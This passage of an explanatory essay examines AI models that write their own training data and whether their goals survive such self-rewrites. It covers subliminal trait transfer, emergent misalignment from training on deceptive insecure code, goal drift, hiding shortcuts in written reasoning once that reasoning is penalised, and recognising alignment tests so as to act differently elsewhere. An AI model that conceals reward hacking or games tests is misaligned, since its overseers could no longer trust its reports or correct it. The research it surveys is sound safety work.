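They could instead write the penalty into the model's instructions, which would give them a text to protect. But the weights determine what the model does with that text, much as MYCIN's interpreter determined what its bleeding rule did. The reward function used in training is also ordinary code, but it stays outside the model. Training changes the weights in whatever way raises the reward, so the model may learn to pursue something that only correlated with reward, such as an empty damage log.

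A model rewrites itself indirectly, by writing training examples, training code or rules for grading answers. A training program then uses these to produce new weights for the same model or a successor. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) calls any such procedure a self-edit. A self-edit could in principle be arbitrary code, but in experiments so far the model usually supplies only data and a few settings, and a fixed program handles the training.

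### A model that writes its own training data

The best-known system of this kind is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used to teach a model facts from short passages:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several alternative lists of statements that follow from it.
2. For each list, a training program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model, which means training it a little further on that list.
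3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. SEAL trains the original model to write more lists like the one whose copy scored best.

After two rounds of 50 passages each, a model with 7 billion weights wrote slightly better training data for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 did:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
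| The passage and its own statements, before SEAL's training | 39.7% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own statements, after SEAL's training | 47.0% |

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before SEAL's training. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

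Zweiger and colleagues also fed the model a stream of passages, updated it after each one, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, although it never collapsed. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this to the lack of any check before SEAL accepts an edit, and adds one that tests each edit first. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, put the cost of forgetting into the reward. Their model chooses which of its own layers to change, and the reward for a choice is

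$$r = u - \lambda f,$$

where $u$ measures how well the model learned the new passage, $f$ how much it lost on the old ones, and $\lambda$ how much the loss counts. The model learned and remembered more than it did under ordinary repeated fine-tuning. During training the system tried ten choices for each passage and kept the best, but in the final evaluation the model made one choice and the update went ahead unchecked. Every update also changes the model that will choose the next one.

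An average score can hide much of what a model forgets. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a model on medical questions and retested it on four unrelated sets of problems. Its answers went from right to wrong on 3.56% of the problems and from wrong to right on 3.61%, so its average changed by only 0.05 points. They reduced such losses by having a frozen copy of the earlier model write practice questions and answers, which they mixed into the new training data. In one experiment, accuracy on four skills the model had not rehearsed fell by 4.34 points without this practice data and rose by 1.07 points with it.

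These experiments measured knowledge and skills, and goals might be more or less durable than either. They do show that a model can lose behaviour nobody is testing for. An average alignment score could likewise stay level while the model improved on some questions and got worse on others.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the data that a model writes for its successor isn't enough to control the successor's goals, as Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Undesirable behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations,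 such as 666. They called this effect subliminal learning.

The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student started from different models, so the numbers don't seem to contain a general code that any model could learn. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on *any* of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. Like Thompson's compiler, which passed on a back door that its source code didn't contain, the teacher passes on something that a reader of the data can't see.

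The effect may depend on how the student is trained. Many researchers fine-tune with a cheap method called LoRA, which leaves a table of weights $W$ as it was and adds a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

$B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so together they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $B$ has a single column, the correction takes 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. Its experiments concentrate on models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably. Even if this explanation is right, the effect remains a concern here, because SEAL and Wang, Gupta and colleagues' system both use LoRA, and in SEAL the model that writes the data and the model that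 learns from it start from the same weights.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to programming, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the model had evidently learned something from the deception and not just from the code.

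According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect occurs across model families, sizes and training methods, even when the correction is a single column times a single row, as in the example above. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

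*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when a different model judged the same answers, or when the threshold for "misaligned" moved. A single rate also doesn't distinguish a model with bad aims from one that training has made generally less capable. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of misconduct and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless counterpart. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

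In all of these experiments, people deliberately chose the harmful data, but a self-training courier could train on such data by accident. If it learned from its highest-scoring days, and some of those days scored well only because it had left damage out of the log, it would be training on examples of concealment. The experiments suggest that this might also affect its behavior outside parcel delivery, but nobody has yet shown this in a model that picks its own data.

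### Drift during a long task

A model can also drift from its goal while its weights stay the same. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal, such as trading shares in a particular way, then exposed them to competing goals over a long simulation. The best agent followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words and parts of words), but every agent drifted to some degree. The drift seemed to come partly from agents increasingly copying patterns in their own earlier output.

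*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models as managers of a fictional hedge fund that was supposed to maximise profit. The models resisted pressure well when they started fresh, but when they took over the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often kept drifting. This matters for self-rewrite because a new version of an agent commonly inherits the old version's notes and logs. Starting the new version with an empty record would prevent this kind of drift, but would also discard any useful experience in the old one. If a training program trains on such records, starting with an empty record may no longer help.

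### A penalty applied to written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This reasoning is the closest thing such models have to readable source code. In October 2026, Google described what happened in a small training run when it accidentally applied a penalty to this reasoning for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. The run was not part of any production model.

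*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

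In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it rests on one small run and one comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A model that wrote its own grading rules could easily make the same mistake, since penalising any mention of cheating looks like a sensible rule.

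### Which of the older tools work on weights

A *fixed core* still protects the machinery around the model. In SEAL, the model can't reach the training program or the test questions, and using a neural network doesn't make these harder to protect than Milawa's kernel. Freezing the original weights works much less well. LoRA leaves them all unchanged, but the correction it adds can produce emergent misalignment with only a few thousand numbers. The faster multiplication likewise changed how the courier's scorer behaved without changing its text. Designers can forbid all updates, but then the model can't learn.

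*Readable comparison of versions* mostly fails. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a list of numbers that nobody can read as a change of goal, and subliminal learning shows that reading the training data can miss the change too. Comparing behaviour works better if it is done answer by answer, as in Cho and colleagues' tests. Researchers can also compare activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes for a given input. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. A warning before the rewrite would be very useful, but they describe an early signal rather than a working check.

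A *proved invariant* requires stating the goal as an exact property of the network, and nobody has done this for a language model. Researchers have proved narrower properties of small networks, such as that slight changes to a particular image can't change its label. Statistical certificates like Wu and colleagues' also work for learned weights because they need only scores, but they still cover only averages. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about weights and training, but it shows how a trait spreads.

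Rollback works best because restoring an earlier copy of the weights file restores the earlier model exactly, and a LoRA correction can be removed without retraining. Repairing the changed model is much less reliable. *Activation Steering* reports an attempt to correct the misaligned Llama model by adding to its activations a direction associated with honesty, taken from the original model. Two versions of the method raised the model's score on an honesty test to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's 56.3%. But the steered model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% and 20.8% of the time, respectively, so the honesty test alone would have been badly misleading.

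If the designers restored last month's courier and retrained it on data the bad version wrote this month, subliminal learning could bring the unwanted trait back. They would have to discard that data as well, and to do that they would need to know when the trouble began.

That makes the *external scorer* important, because rollback needs something to trigger it. An outside test can judge the model by its behaviour, so it doesn't matter that the goal isn't written as text. But the test covers only the situations it includes, and models are getting better at recognising tests. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two apart, often because a setting looked fake or a temptation looked planted. A model that can do this could behave well in the alignment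 tests and differently elsewhere. Google's training run suggests keeping some evidence, such as the written reasoning, out of the score as a precaution.

### Whether there is a "self"

One could object that none of this is really self-rewrite. A program like Eurisko changed its own rules, whereas people at AI companies decide which data to use, which training runs to start and which model to release. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. He argues that each automated loop replaces human judgment with a particular signal, and that this works best where a computer can check the answer, as with code. He cites a study in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the experimental set-up but did very badly at choosing hypotheses and abandoning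 approaches that had failed.

The other side points to how much of the work AI now does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude writes much of that code, and the engineer directs and reviews the work. Anthropic adds that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

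The most detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise METR.
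- On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, it is 1.4 times.
- Perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, which METR calls a guess.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the last of these. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and reported that humans remain involved where AI has taken over some components.

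Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, its effect on researchers must be much larger. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI hasn't sped up, so better methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding those methods, effective labour $L$ must satisfy $L^{1/2} \approx 2$ to $3$, which makes it 4 to 9 times as large. Allowing for the easiest discoveries running out, she estimates that it is about 10 times as large, with wide uncertainty. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter about equally.

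Salvaggio is right that the model does not rewrite itself on its own. When the question is whether a goal is kept, the system is the model together with the company that trains it, just as Kenton and colleagues' thermostat was an agent only together with its designers. The people in that system can notice that a successor has changed and refuse to release it, which no part of Eurisko could do. How well this protects the goal depends on how closely they look. An engineer who spends the same hours on eight times as much code can give each line an eighth of the attention. People may also notice a change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
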